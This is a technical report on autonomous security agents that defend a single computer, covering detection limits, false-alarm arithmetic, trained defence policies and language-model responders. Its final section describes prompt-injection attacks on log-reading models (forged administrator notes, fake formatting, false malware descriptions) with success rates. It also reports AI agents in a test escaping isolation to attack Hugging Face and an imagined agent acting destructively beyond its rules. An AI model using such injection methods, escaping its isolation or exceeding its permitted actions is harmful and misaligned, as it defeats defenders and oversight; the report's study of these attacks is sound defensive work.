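# Autonomous security agents that defend a single computer: their limits against capable attackers

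## What an autonomous host security agent is and why its powers are limited

An autonomous host security agent is a program that runs on the computer it protects, called the host. It searches for signs of attack and responds without waiting for a person to approve each step. The host may be an office server, a laptop, a phone or the control computer of a vehicle. Many organisations defend their hosts remotely. Software on each host sends records to a security centre, where analysts and larger systems assess them and order a response. The autonomous agent is meant for times when that arrangement fails or is too slow.

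*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario in which technicians servicing a parked military vehicle plug in a diagnostic computer that someone has already infected. Hostile code copies itself to the computer that manages the vehicle. It records traffic on the internal network, probes the other onboard computers for openings, breaks into the system through which the crew receives tasks and reports its status, and then tries to reach the radio. The vehicle never leaves the park, warnings get out, and a maintenance team finds the infection. In the field, the same vehicle might have its radio jammed or be under orders to keep silent. The crew, if there is one, would not be security specialists, so anything that could stop the code would have to be on board already.

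Hostile code of this kind is called malware. The harm it can do depends on its privilege, which is the level of access the machine grants to a program. The operating system (Windows, Linux or Android, for example) divides the processor, memory, files and network among programs and enforces limits on each program. An ordinary program can usually change only its user's files. A program with administrator rights can install software, stop other programs and alter security settings. Code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read and change almost everything on the host, including the records that other programs rely on. A security agent and the malware it opposes compete for these privilege levels on the same machine.

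Companies already run security software on their hosts, sold commercially as endpoint detection and response (EDR). It collects telemetry (records of running programs, file changes, logins and network traffic) and sends it to a central console. It can also block a program or cut the host off from the network, either by a preset rule or on an analyst's order. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls most current defence tools watchers and wants a "doer", a program that also plans a response of several steps and repairs the damage afterwards. He grants that watchers take some actions, such as quarantining files and stopping suspicious connections. The difference is therefore one of degree, and lies mostly in what happens after the first block, when by his account people have to take over.

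### The NATO design and its two premises

A NATO research group produced a detailed design for such an agent. The group, IST-152, ran from 2016 to 2020 under Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory and studied how software might defend military computers largely by itself. Its main product was the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), a reference architecture first published in 2018 and greatly expanded in 2019. AICA specifies the parts an agent needs and the inputs and outputs of each, but builders can still use it to make very different agents. An international working group later continued to develop the idea.

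Two premises support it. The first is that experts are scarce. The number of computers worth attacking grows faster than the number of people able to defend them, and a self-driving car or a drone will hardly ever have a specialist aboard. The second is that the link to the security centre may be unreliable during an attack. Kott points out that sophisticated malware may degrade or fake this link early on, so that the centre receives either no reports or false reports that all is well.

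A shortage of experts is a reason to automate, but the automation could run in the security centre and serve ten thousand hosts from there. An unreliable link to the centre is a reason to make decisions on the host itself. Kott adds that the response must come within seconds or less if criminals take control of a car on a motorway. The case for a fully autonomous agent is therefore strongest for vehicles, drones and remote equipment. It is weaker for an office server with staff on call, though an intruder who cuts the server's link at night puts it in much the same position as the vehicle.

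### Five functions

Kott and colleagues divide the agent's work into five functions. An appendix to their design describes 28 seconds of work by an imaginary agent, Blue-17, on a device such as an Android phone. The times only illustrate the order of events and were not measured.

The agent's first function is sensing and world state identification. It gathers data about the host and its own condition, puts them into a common format, and compares them with stored patterns. If the data match a pattern that signals trouble, the agent starts the next function. Blue-17 checks network traffic and scans event logs for failed logins, abnormal crashes and programs that gain extra privileges. It misses the malware's entry but detects suspicious activity a tenth of a second later.

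In planning and action selection, one component draws on a repertoire of possible responses to produce one or more plans for dealing with the problem. Another checks the plans against the agent's goals and the technical state of the host, removes steps that do not fit, and adds preparatory or precautionary ones. When there is not enough time for this process, the agent may have to fall back on simple rules that tie a fixed response to a given condition.

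Collaboration and negotiation means communicating with other agents, a command centre or a human operator, mainly when the agent cannot reach a usable conclusion from its own data. Blue-17 asks its command node for instructions. If it gets no answer within three seconds, it asks two neighbouring agents, and at ten seconds it stops waiting. Each message is a risk because traffic between agents can reveal their presence to the malware.

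During action execution, the agent carries out the chosen plan in order, checks that each step worked, monitors the effects on the host and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong. At twelve seconds, Blue-17 diverts the malware's communications into a honeypot, a decoy system where defenders can observe an intruder. It chooses this milder action because the detection is uncertain and no second opinion has arrived.

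The learning function compares the results with the goals and merges the lessons into the agent's stored knowledge. The appendix includes a warning that an agent whose calls to its command node keep failing might learn that such calls are useless and stop making them, an outcome its commanders would especially want to avoid.

The working group spent 2021 building a first prototype, AICAproto21, from open-source components in containers, which are self-contained packages of software. The prototype showed that the agent could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action. The group concentrated on the framework, so it tried only a narrow set of scenarios and left automated reasoning for later. AICAproto21 is therefore evidence that the parts can work together, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could outplan an intruder.

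Users tried a prototype agent in a NATO exercise in November 2022. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) report that six teams had to pursue set objectives, including monitoring a simulated power grid, while obstructing the other teams. Three teams, chosen at random, had the agent. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the American research centre that developed the prototype, all six teams kept their grids online, so this result does not distinguish the teams with the agent from those without it. The laboratory also says the prototype advises its users on next steps, so the exercise tested an assistant more than an autonomous defender. Blakely and colleagues list automated responses among the things that still needed work.

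### Four kinds of limit

Any agent that designers can build will be a bounded agent, meaning that its privileges, permitted actions, knowledge or computing resources fall short of what a complete defence would need. Designers impose some of these bounds as precautions, but others would remain no matter how much risk they accepted.

An agent's privileges determine what it can read and change. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a workshop that the NATO group held in Prague, lists data an agent might use: network traffic, event logs, hardware measurements such as processor load and temperature, information about the mission, and the operating system's own traces, down to the execution of kernel code. An ordinary program can read little of the operating system's trace data. Designers can give the agent more access, which helps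 it detect attacks, but a fault in a program with kernel access can crash the whole machine, and an attacker who captures the program gains its access. Safety is therefore one reason to keep the agent's privileges low. Designers also cannot reserve a privilege level for the agent alone, and malware that reaches the same level inside the operating system can do to the agent much of what the agent can do to it.

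The limits on what an agent may do are almost entirely deliberate. With administrator rights, an agent could delete nearly any file on the host, but its rules of engagement, the conditions its owners set for acting, may put most of those files off limits. Kott and colleagues allow destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only on the computer where the agent resides. They let it copy itself to another friendly machine only under exceptional and specified conditions. They set these limits because nobody can guarantee that the agent will not break the computer it defends. For weapons, the workshop report by Kott and colleagues also suggests a physical barrier, with the lethal equipment kept on a separate tier that even a rogue agent cannot reach.

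The rest of Blue-17's 28 seconds shows that such rules are hard to follow. At 23 seconds, Blue-17 receives a late reply whose digital signature is invalid from a neighbouring agent. It concludes that attackers may control the neighbour, quarantines it, and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. The same document confines destructive acts to the agent's own host, but here Blue-17 acts destructively on another computer because of one invalid signature. The exception for self-copying may cover the replacement, but it hardly covers the quarantine.

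The AICA design assumes that the agent generally lacks a full or accurate picture of the host and must infer part of it, a limit that nobody chose. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) explains why the agent cannot easily overcome this limit by learning during operation. It has few observations to learn from, and hardly any are labeled with their meaning. Some mislead by accident, and the adversary may have planted others. Records for training in advance are also hard to obtain. Legal or institutional rules keep many of them out of reach, and a military device with little storage may erase the useful ones before it returns from its mission.

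Designers choose how the agent gets its limited knowledge of the host. The agent can build a model of the host on the spot, which takes memory and processing power, or load one from outside, which requires regular downloads. Loading a model uses less of the host's memory and processing power, but it depends on an outside connection, and the agent was made autonomous because that connection can be lost.

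The remaining limit is computing resources, and its severity depends on where the host is. An agent in a building can expect enough electricity, cooling and processing power for demanding work, but one on a vehicle or a soldier's equipment cannot, so the AICA requirements include working with limited memory and processor time. AICAproto21 had the same problem, since running several containers at once could strain a low-power host such as a drone. Kott argues that sending the hard calculations to a bigger machine elsewhere would not solve this, because the adversary will interfere with the connection. He also judged that the AI of 2018 was not good enough for a real battlefield. AI has improved enormously since then, but the strongest models run in data centres, and a host that has lost its connection can use only what its own processor can run. This is unavoidable on a vehicle, while on an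 office server it depends largely on budget.

### What a capable attacker can do

How much the limits matter depends on who is attacking. A modest agent may be enough against old, common malware that its stored patterns cover. In the rest of this report, a "capable attacker" is one who can gain administrator rights on the host, study the agent beforehand and adapt during the attack.

Each of the attacker's abilities exploits a different limit of the agent. Administrator rights remove any privilege advantage the agent had over the malware, so the attacker can try to stop programs, alter logs and change settings. An attacker who can study the agent gets a copy, runs it in a laboratory, and reworks the malware until it raises no alarm. If the agent is a commercial product, buying or stealing a licence may be enough to get one. Studying the agent also reveals which actions its rules forbid it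 to take, and so where the attacker is safe from it. When the agent blocks one route, an attacker who can adapt tries another, perhaps one that matches none of the agent's stored patterns. The AICA designers assume that malware built with an agent in mind will try to find and destroy it, so they require the agent to conceal itself.

Adapting an attack used to require a skilled person, but AI is changing that. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. AI agents can work around the clock, change methods mid-operation and vary the traces they leave, which weakens any defence that depends on recognising known attacks.

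In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

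Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The company published it before it knew whose agents were responsible. The intruders got in through a malicious dataset, used a data-processing job to gain server-level control, collected credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Its staff then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

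The incident is good evidence that automated attackers can gain privilege and sustain a long operation. But the defenders had telemetry from many machines, people to call on, and enough computing power to run a large model themselves. A vehicle with a jammed radio has none of these, so the incident doesn't test how well an isolated host agent would do. Isolation can also hamper the attacker, because malware that has lost contact with its human or AI controllers has only the host's own processor to run on. An attacker can avoid this by blocking only the defenders' traffic and keeping a channel open for the malware.

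Kott writes that malware may overcome the agent's "inevitably limited" capabilities, making outside intervention necessary. He does not say at what point this happens. That leaves open which attacks a limited agent can defeat alone, and when an attacker with equal rights on the same machine begins to exploit the agent's limits.

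## What the agent can and cannot detect

An agent can respond only to attacks it notices. Suppose an office worker opens an invoice that arrived by email. The word processor starts PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, and PowerShell downloads and runs a small program. Four minutes later the program reads a file of saved passwords and connects to an address outside the company. For each step, the operating system records the program that took it, the program that started that one, the user account, and the time. The agent has to decide from these records whether the activity is an attack.

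No single step proves an attack, since administrators download programs with PowerShell every day and browsers read saved passwords. An agent may therefore apply several kinds of detector, usually starting with those that need the least computation.

### From telemetry to verdict

The check that takes the least computation compares the downloaded file with signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Vendors keep the details of their detectors secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a research replica called OBELISK, described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). It has 236 signatures and a list of known harmless Windows files, and a match with either classifies the file within hundredths of a second. The team kept false alarms negligible by discarding every signature that matched a harmless training file, but the signatures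 and the list together correctly classified only about 13 per cent of the test files. Signatures miss malware that nobody has analysed yet, and often miss old malware whose author has rearranged its bytes.

Behaviour rules describe actions instead of bytes. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how host detectors reason about time, gives the example of a rule that matches any program that reads a credential file and opens an outbound connection within ten minutes. The program from the invoice fits this rule, but it would evade it by waiting eleven minutes before connecting or by having a second program open the connection. A broader rule would catch both evasions but would also match more harmless activity. Several of the survey's patterns also match legitimate administration, so a match proves only that the behaviour occurred.

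An anomaly detector learns what is usual for a user or machine and scores departures from it. On an accountant's laptop, a word processor that starts PowerShell may get a high score even if the malware is new. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) says that such detectors tend to use a lot of processing power and that an attacker may gradually train them to treat hostile activity as normal.

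Someone also has to decide what score should trigger an alarm. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examine a common rule that sets the threshold at the highest score from a harmless trial period. If that period contained N items, the next harmless item has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold, even if nothing about the host has changed. When they gave one detector only part of its trial data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. A newly installed agent that has recorded little ordinary work is also prone to false alarms.

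Classifiers train on large collections of harmful and harmless files to estimate the probability that a new file is malware. OBELISK's first classifier examines the file without running it, which takes a fraction of a second. The faster versions accept this result if the probability is close to 0 or 1. They run the remaining files in an emulator, a simulated computer where the files can run safely, and a second classifier classifies them by their behaviour. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file, and some malware detects the emulator and does nothing harmful until it is outside.

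Classifiers also become less accurate over time. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 classifiers on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a detector misses no malware and raises no false alarms. The score of MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, fell from 0.99 on files from the training period to 0.52 on the later ones. The score of the best model, which uses features chosen by experts, fell from 0.99 to 0.78. The dates come from the files themselves and malware authors can forge them, so the rate of decline is uncertain. Still, an agent that has been out of contact for months probably has an outdated classifier.

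### Why no detector can be perfect

Better engineering can reduce the agent's detection errors but cannot remove them all. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. It then proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus.

Suppose that such a program exists, and call it D. A programmer can then write another program, C, which contains D and follows three steps:

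1. Run D on C itself.
2. If D answers "virus", stop without infecting anything.
3. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If D outputs "virus", C never infects anything. If D outputs "not a virus", C infects another program. D is wrong in both cases, but it was supposed to be right about every program, so D cannot exist.

Cohen extended the result from detecting viruses by their appearance to detecting them by their behaviour. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, can produce a new version of itself, so it counts as a virus by his definition, though a legitimate one. Whether a run of the compiler spreads an infection depends on the text it receives. Perfect detection by behaviour would therefore require perfect detection of infections in that text by appearance, which Cohen had already proved impossible.

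Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), explains that similar arguments apply to other kinds of malicious behaviour, but warns against overstating them. The proof shows that every detector which always gives an answer is wrong about some program, but such programs may be rare, and a detector may still be right nearly all the time. Designers can also trade one kind of error for the other. A detector could avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. Useful detectors fall between these extremes, and many favour one kind of error, as OBELISK's signatures do by allowing many misses in return for very few false alarms.

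The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real memory is finite, so a detector could in principle follow a program through every state the machine can be in. This is infeasible in practice because even a very small computer has more possible states than the known universe has atoms.

A more useful approach is to restrict what a program can do instead of predicting what it will do. Evans describes a wrapper that redirects all of a program's file changes to temporary copies and later deletes the copies. The program then cannot infect any lasting file, even if it is a virus, but it also cannot save the user's work. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect detector that watches programs run and interrupts malicious behaviour, provided someone could define that behaviour precisely. Cohen's compiler example suggests how hard such a definition would be to write, since a ban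 on modifying programs would stop compilers and software updates as well as viruses.

Cohen also observed that although a detector can be built for any particular virus, a virus can be built to get past any particular detector. His example virus began with the line 1234567, which a scanner could look for, but its author could defeat the scanner by changing the line to 123456. A capable attacker with a copy of the agent can likewise alter malware to get past it. This is a more serious problem for a host agent than the theorem, because it concerns the malware that an attacker actually wants to use.

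### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. In an illustrative case, 10,000 hosts each judge 1,000 events a day, and 10 of these 10 million events are malicious. The detector catches 95 per cent of malicious events, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it mistakes for attacks, is 0.01 per cent. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and an average of 9.5 correct ones.

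| | Malicious events | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Share that raises an alarm | 95% | 0.01% |
| Alarms per day | 9.5 | about 1,000 |

With 9.5 real alarms for every 1,000 false ones, about 0.94 per cent of alarms are real. Catching every malicious event would raise that share only to about 1 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

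Axelsson made the same argument with a smaller installation that produces a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and mistook one harmless record in 100,000 for an attack, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it mistook one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be. Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

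An autonomous agent has no officer to ignore its false alarms. In the illustrative example, each host has a false alarm about once every ten days and a correct one about once every three years. An agent that acted on every alarm would be wrong more than a hundred times for each time it was right, and each mistake could interrupt the host's work.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. If the second check passes 95 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 9 real and 10 false alarms remain each day. In practice the mistakes often overlap, since an administrator's unusual but harmless command may look suspicious to both detectors. Alarms are also more reliable when malicious events are more common. On a host where one event in 1,000 is malicious, about 90 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be real. An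 agent therefore has reason to act more readily when it has independent evidence that its host is under attack, such as a reliable warning received before the connection failed.

Published accuracy figures can hide how many alarms are false. ThreaTrace is a detector that scores the processes, files and connections in a graph of a host's activity. Its reported precision on CADETS, a public dataset from the US military research agency DARPA, is 0.938, which should mean that about 94% of its alarms are correct. Moon and colleagues found that only 7 of its 994 alarms fell on items that ThreaTrace's own list marks as part of the attack. The reported figure is higher because the scoring gives credit for attack items near an alarm and leaves out false alarms near attack items. The results also depend on which list of attack items is used. ThreaTrace's list has 12,852 items, while one that another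 detector uses has 46. Nine alarms hit items on the shorter list, where random choice would have been unlikely to hit even one, so ThreaTrace does find part of the attack, but among almost a thousand other alarms.

Even a correct alarm may be of little use for choosing a response. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) found in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* that several detectors reveal an attack but give too little detail about the processes involved to support an investigation. A human analyst can look further, but an agent working alone may detect that something is wrong on the host without being able to identify which program to stop.

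### How attackers avoid detection

Attackers can make themselves harder to detect by using the same tools as administrators. Heinzl and Nissl note that activity through PowerShell and similar Windows tools leaves records that closely resemble those of ordinary administration. Such an attack may involve no foreign file for a signature to match. Stricter rules produce more false alarms on the hosts where administrators are busiest.

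Encryption hides the content of files and messages from any detector that lacks the key. A network sensor can still record the addresses, times and sizes of encrypted messages, but it may let the attacker's instructions through because it cannot read them.

An attacker can exploit the agent's limited memory by spreading the work over days or weeks. Many detectors divide their records into periods and analyze each period separately. A rule that links a download to a data theft within 72 hours will not connect them if the attacker waits four days. A longer period requires more storage and processing, and it makes more harmless events match the rule.

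An attacker can mislead a classifier by changing parts of a file that do not affect how the program runs. For instance, adding material from harmless programs may make the file look harmless overall. None of these methods requires tampering with the telemetry, although malware with kernel access can falsify that too. In 28 of the 38 detector papers that Heinzl and Nissl audited, the designers either trusted the telemetry or did not consider tampering.

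### Tests against adaptive attackers

Ponte and colleagues tested OBELISK against attackers with four levels of knowledge. All of them started from the same 700 malware samples and added content without breaking the malware. When the attackers did not know the signatures, the signature stage of the standard version stopped about 75 per cent of the attacks. When they knew the signatures and avoided adding content that matched them, it stopped about 25 per cent. Some of the remaining attacks failed at later stages.

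The effectiveness of the later stages depended heavily on computing power. The version that needed the least computing power to train caught about 96 per cent of unmodified malware and had a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, but its emulation stage stopped almost none of the modified files that had passed the first two stages. The standard version withstood attacks best overall, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. A drone's computer would probably have to use a weaker version that needs less computing power.

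Ponte and colleagues expect their results to overstate the defence's strength, because none of the attacks targeted the emulation stage or used feedback from the complete system. However, the signatures came from public collections, and a vendor's private set might withstand the attacks better.

The EXE-Bench tests let attackers adjust a file over up to 500 attempts, using the detector's answers as a guide. Ponte and colleagues summarised the results in an index from 0 to 1, which is higher if detection keeps working as attackers change more of the file. The model with expert-chosen features scored 0.80, MalConv scored 0.18, and a model that treats files as images scored 0.01. The index is not a detection rate, but the gap shows that the choice of classifier matters greatly and that very high accuracy on ordinary malware is a poor guide to performance under attack.

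Detectors that analyse behaviour have done better in recent tests. In the usual test, the attacker surrounds a malicious program with fake harmless events so that it looks like a normal one. *ProvAgent* (2026) cites earlier work in which this defeated several older detectors, and reports that its own detector remained stable. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes SHIELD, a detector that uses a large language model. After researchers added 4,000 fake events to CADETS, SHIELD identified 14 malicious items instead of 15, and its false positives rose from 0 to 3. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), adding between 1,000 and 5,000 fake events hid none of the malicious items the detector had found, though false positives rose slightly.

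This is progress against a known trick, but all three tests reused an attack that other researchers had designed against earlier detectors. A capable attacker would study the new detector and design an attack for it. Moon and colleagues also point out that the events added as padding to a malicious program may themselves trigger the alarm, so an alarm doesn't prove that the detector recognised the original malicious act. A language model like SHIELD's may also be too large for an isolated host to run.

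Some published scores are too high even without an attacker. Moon and colleagues found that the released code of four detectors used the correct answers for the test data to choose settings. When they stopped this in four configurations in a common test framework, the scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same, so such tests can still help a designer choose among detectors, but they are less useful for predicting how many attacks an agent will catch in real use.

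### What a position on the host adds

An agent on the host has access to evidence that a network sensor lacks. A network sensor cannot monitor the host's file system, and encrypted traffic may hide malware from it (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019, *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*). But malware that arrives encrypted has to decrypt its code before the processor can run it. An agent with enough privilege can then examine the code in memory, along with the files the malware opens and the programs it starts.

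Attempts to hide can also leave evidence. An intruder may change a file's date to make it look old. If the operating system has separately recorded when a program last wrote to the file, the two times will differ. Heinzl and Nissl caution that harmless operations and clock errors can cause the same mismatch, so the agent has to rule these out first. The comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the malware.

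The agent can also deceive attackers with decoys, such as a file that looks like a list of passwords but that no user or ordinary program has a reason to open. Because harmless access is rare, an alarm from a decoy is much more likely to be real than one from a detector that judges thousands of ordinary events. Working slowly or using an administrator's tools doesn't help the attacker much, since opening the file once is enough to set off the alarm. If one in ten of the files that look valuable is a decoy and the attacker cannot tell which, opening ten at random has about a 65 per cent chance of setting off an alarm.

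Decoys do nothing against an attacker who already knows which file to take, or who wants only to shut the machine down. Backup and search programs open files in bulk, so the agent must make exceptions for them. Malware may try to act through one of those programs. An attacker who has studied a copy of the agent may learn what its decoys look like, so the decoys' names, contents and locations need to differ from host to host.

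## How the agent chooses a response and how an attacker can steer the choice

Suppose the agent has raised an alarm about the program that came with the invoice. It could stop the program, quarantine the file, cut the computer off from the network, or wait for more evidence. The best choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, what each action would interrupt, and what the attacker will do next. Designers can leave this choice to fixed rules, to a policy trained in simulation, or to a large language model.

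### Fixed rules

A fixed rule pairs a condition with an action. The agent compares a few facts about the alarm, such as its type, its score and the program involved, with each rule's condition and chooses the action that the designer paired with the matching condition. A rule for the invoice attack might be to stop a program and quarantine its file if the program is unknown, it reads saved passwords and the alarm score is above 0.9.

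Companies call a collection of such rules a playbook. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that playbooks already isolate or reinstall machines without a person's approval. The researchers know of no defender in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning.

People can check rules, which is one reason to prefer them. A playbook that depends on five yes-or-no facts has only 32 possible inputs, and a tester can try them all before installation. An attacker with a copy of the playbook can run the same tests, and may find that a score of 0.89 leads only to a log entry.

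Rules also fail when an attack matches none of their conditions. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Carefully tuned rules detected 85 per cent of attacks of the types that existed during tuning, but only 22 per cent of attacks of ten types that Canale wrote afterwards. These rules only detect attacks, but rules that choose responses depend on their conditions in the same way.

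### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program practises on simulated attacks and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher scores. The state is the full condition of the simulated network at one moment, including which hosts the attacker controls. The defender sees only part of it, called the observation. An action is something the defender can do, such as restoring a host to a clean copy. The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each step, which is negative when the defender suffers harm or takes an action that carries a penalty.

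The policy takes an observation, computes a probability for each available action, usually with a neural network, and outputs one action. Training aims to maximize the policy's expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, over an attack of T steps. It uses the total because a good response may reduce the reward at first. For example, restoring a host might lose one point now but prevent a loss of twenty later.

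Many researchers train such policies in CybORG, a network simulator that also hosts a series of competitions called the CAGE challenges. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, as a network of 13 hosts in three sections separated by firewalls. The attacker starts among the office users' machines and must pass through the company's servers to reach an operational target. The defender observes 52 bits, four for each host. Even this small network allows 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, bit patterns, so a tester cannot check the policy's response to every pattern the way they could check every response in the playbook.

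CAGE 4 is larger and has five defending agents, each responsible for part of a network whose size changes from one simulated attack to the next. The reward falls when users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action. In both challenges, the policies defend a network and can act on many hosts. A host agent defends one machine and has fewer options, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how it would perform.

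The early policies were fragile. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute listed the ability to work on unfamiliar networks among the requirements for real use. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) showed in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that Cardiff, one of the best CAGE 2 entries, was far from meeting this requirement. Cardiff had two specialist policies, one for an attacker that heads straight for the target and one for an attacker that explores. When King and colleagues made both attackers do nothing on about half their turns, Cardiff chose the wrong policy against the explorer, and in the worst case its score worsened by 1,982 per cent.

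Changes in how the data represented the network could do similar damage. King and colleagues built one policy that read its hosts from a list in a fixed order. When they shuffled the list, the policy performed about as badly as a defender choosing actions at random.

Newer policies largely solve this problem by treating the network as a graph, with hosts as points and connections as lines. The policy applies the same calculation to every host, wherever it appears in the list. The shuffle changed the scores of two such policies by less than 2 per cent. Both policies could also defend larger networks without retraining, although adding eight hosts at once made them clearly worse. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) presents an extension to existing agents with the same purpose.

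A policy with a better representation of the network is still vulnerable to a better attacker. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to plan attacks. The planner read a summary of earlier attacks and wrote a strategy, which another model turned into a program and ran against the defender. Training rewarded the planner for successful steps and penalised it for failed ones. The attacks increased the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders by 138 to 930 per cent, with an average of 628 per cent. In another simulator, CyberWheel, the attacker reduced the defender's reward by over 99 per cent. It also learned to abandon a host after repeated failures in case the host was a decoy, so decoys may be less effective against an attacker that can practise.

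Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each defender, using thousands of recorded encounters. This is realistic for an attacker who has a copy of the agent in a laboratory, but not for one encountering it for the first time. Rice and colleagues made a much simpler change. They made the standard scripted attacker more likely to do damage and to return to hosts it already controlled. The losses of the two best-known CAGE 4 defenders rose about sixfold, even though the attacker did no learning.

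Smaller differences between scores are less informative. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of an identical policy could differ by up to 14.9 points because the policy chooses partly at random, while the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard was 4.65 points. Average scores also varied from −190 to −317 across three runs of one defender's repaired training procedure with different random seeds. A designer who tests one policy therefore learns little about the next one the same procedure will produce.

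A score can even change when the protection stays the same. The CAGE 4 simulator discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy, but deducts a point if the order was to restore a host. The standard observation does not show whether an agent is busy, so the leading defenders use added code to check. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in one of them, its score fell by 146 points, although it carried out the same actions.

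### Agents built on language models

A large language model takes text as input and generates a continuation piece by piece. To turn it into an agent, designers add a program that collects evidence, sends it to the model, carries out the action the model outputs, and includes the result in the next input. In a host agent, the input might be the alarm, a description of the computer and an excerpt from its logs, and the output might be a diagnosis and a proposed action.

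*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Its model can propose only a few kinds of action, such as blocking a network address, stopping a program or quarantining a file, and ordinary software checks each proposal before turning it into a command. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. All 36 proposals for password-guessing attacks were correct. When someone misused a valid account, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address but never disabling the account. The address stood out in the log, but an attacker with a working password could return from another address.

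The time from alert to proposal ranged from 19 to 58 seconds. That may be fast enough for an office computer, but it is too slow for Kott's car on the motorway.

A language model can also revise its plan during an attack. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) guesses the attacker's tactics, proposes an action and predicts which alerts will follow. If the actual alerts differ substantially from the prediction, it corrects its guess and plans again. It can do this for combinations of events that no rule covers, which is the main reason to use a language model.

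### When the evidence contains instructions

The model receives its instructions and its evidence as text in the same input, and attackers write some of the evidence. They choose the username in a failed login, the web address they request, the names of their files and the text inside their malware. Prompt injection means placing text in such material to influence the model that reads it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that the attacker needs no extra effort to deliver this text, because the logging system records it automatically along with the attack.

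Attackers who simply order the model to ignore its instructions now mostly fail. Pandey and Bhujang found that such orders never made a model label a malicious log entry as harmless. False information works better. A log field may contain a forged note from an administrator, or formatting that makes the evidence appear to end early with a harmless verdict. Malware may contain text describing it as a legitimate security product. Warning the model to treat log text only as data gives limited protection, because the model can obey the warning and still rely on a false explanation in that data.

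Three sets of tests from 2026 measured how often attackers succeed. Pandey and Bhujang inserted text into synthetic logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. Canale let an attacker write a cover story, see the verdict and try again, with up to eight attempts against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and four against Gemini 4. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added false product descriptions to 35 malware files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had previously recognised, without changing what the files do.

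| Test and model | What counts as success | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, GPT-4o mini, forged authority | Attack labelled harmless | 68% | 15–33% |
| Pandey and Bhujang, GPT-4o mini, forged formatting | Summary hides or plays down the attack | 96% | 27–75% |
| Pandey and Bhujang, GPT-4o mini, forged formatting | Model advises against action | 39% | 8–37% |
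| Canale, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Alert dismissed | 56% | 30% |
| Canale, Gemini 4 | Alert dismissed | 17% | 8% |
| Choi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Malware labelled harmless | 83% | 43% |

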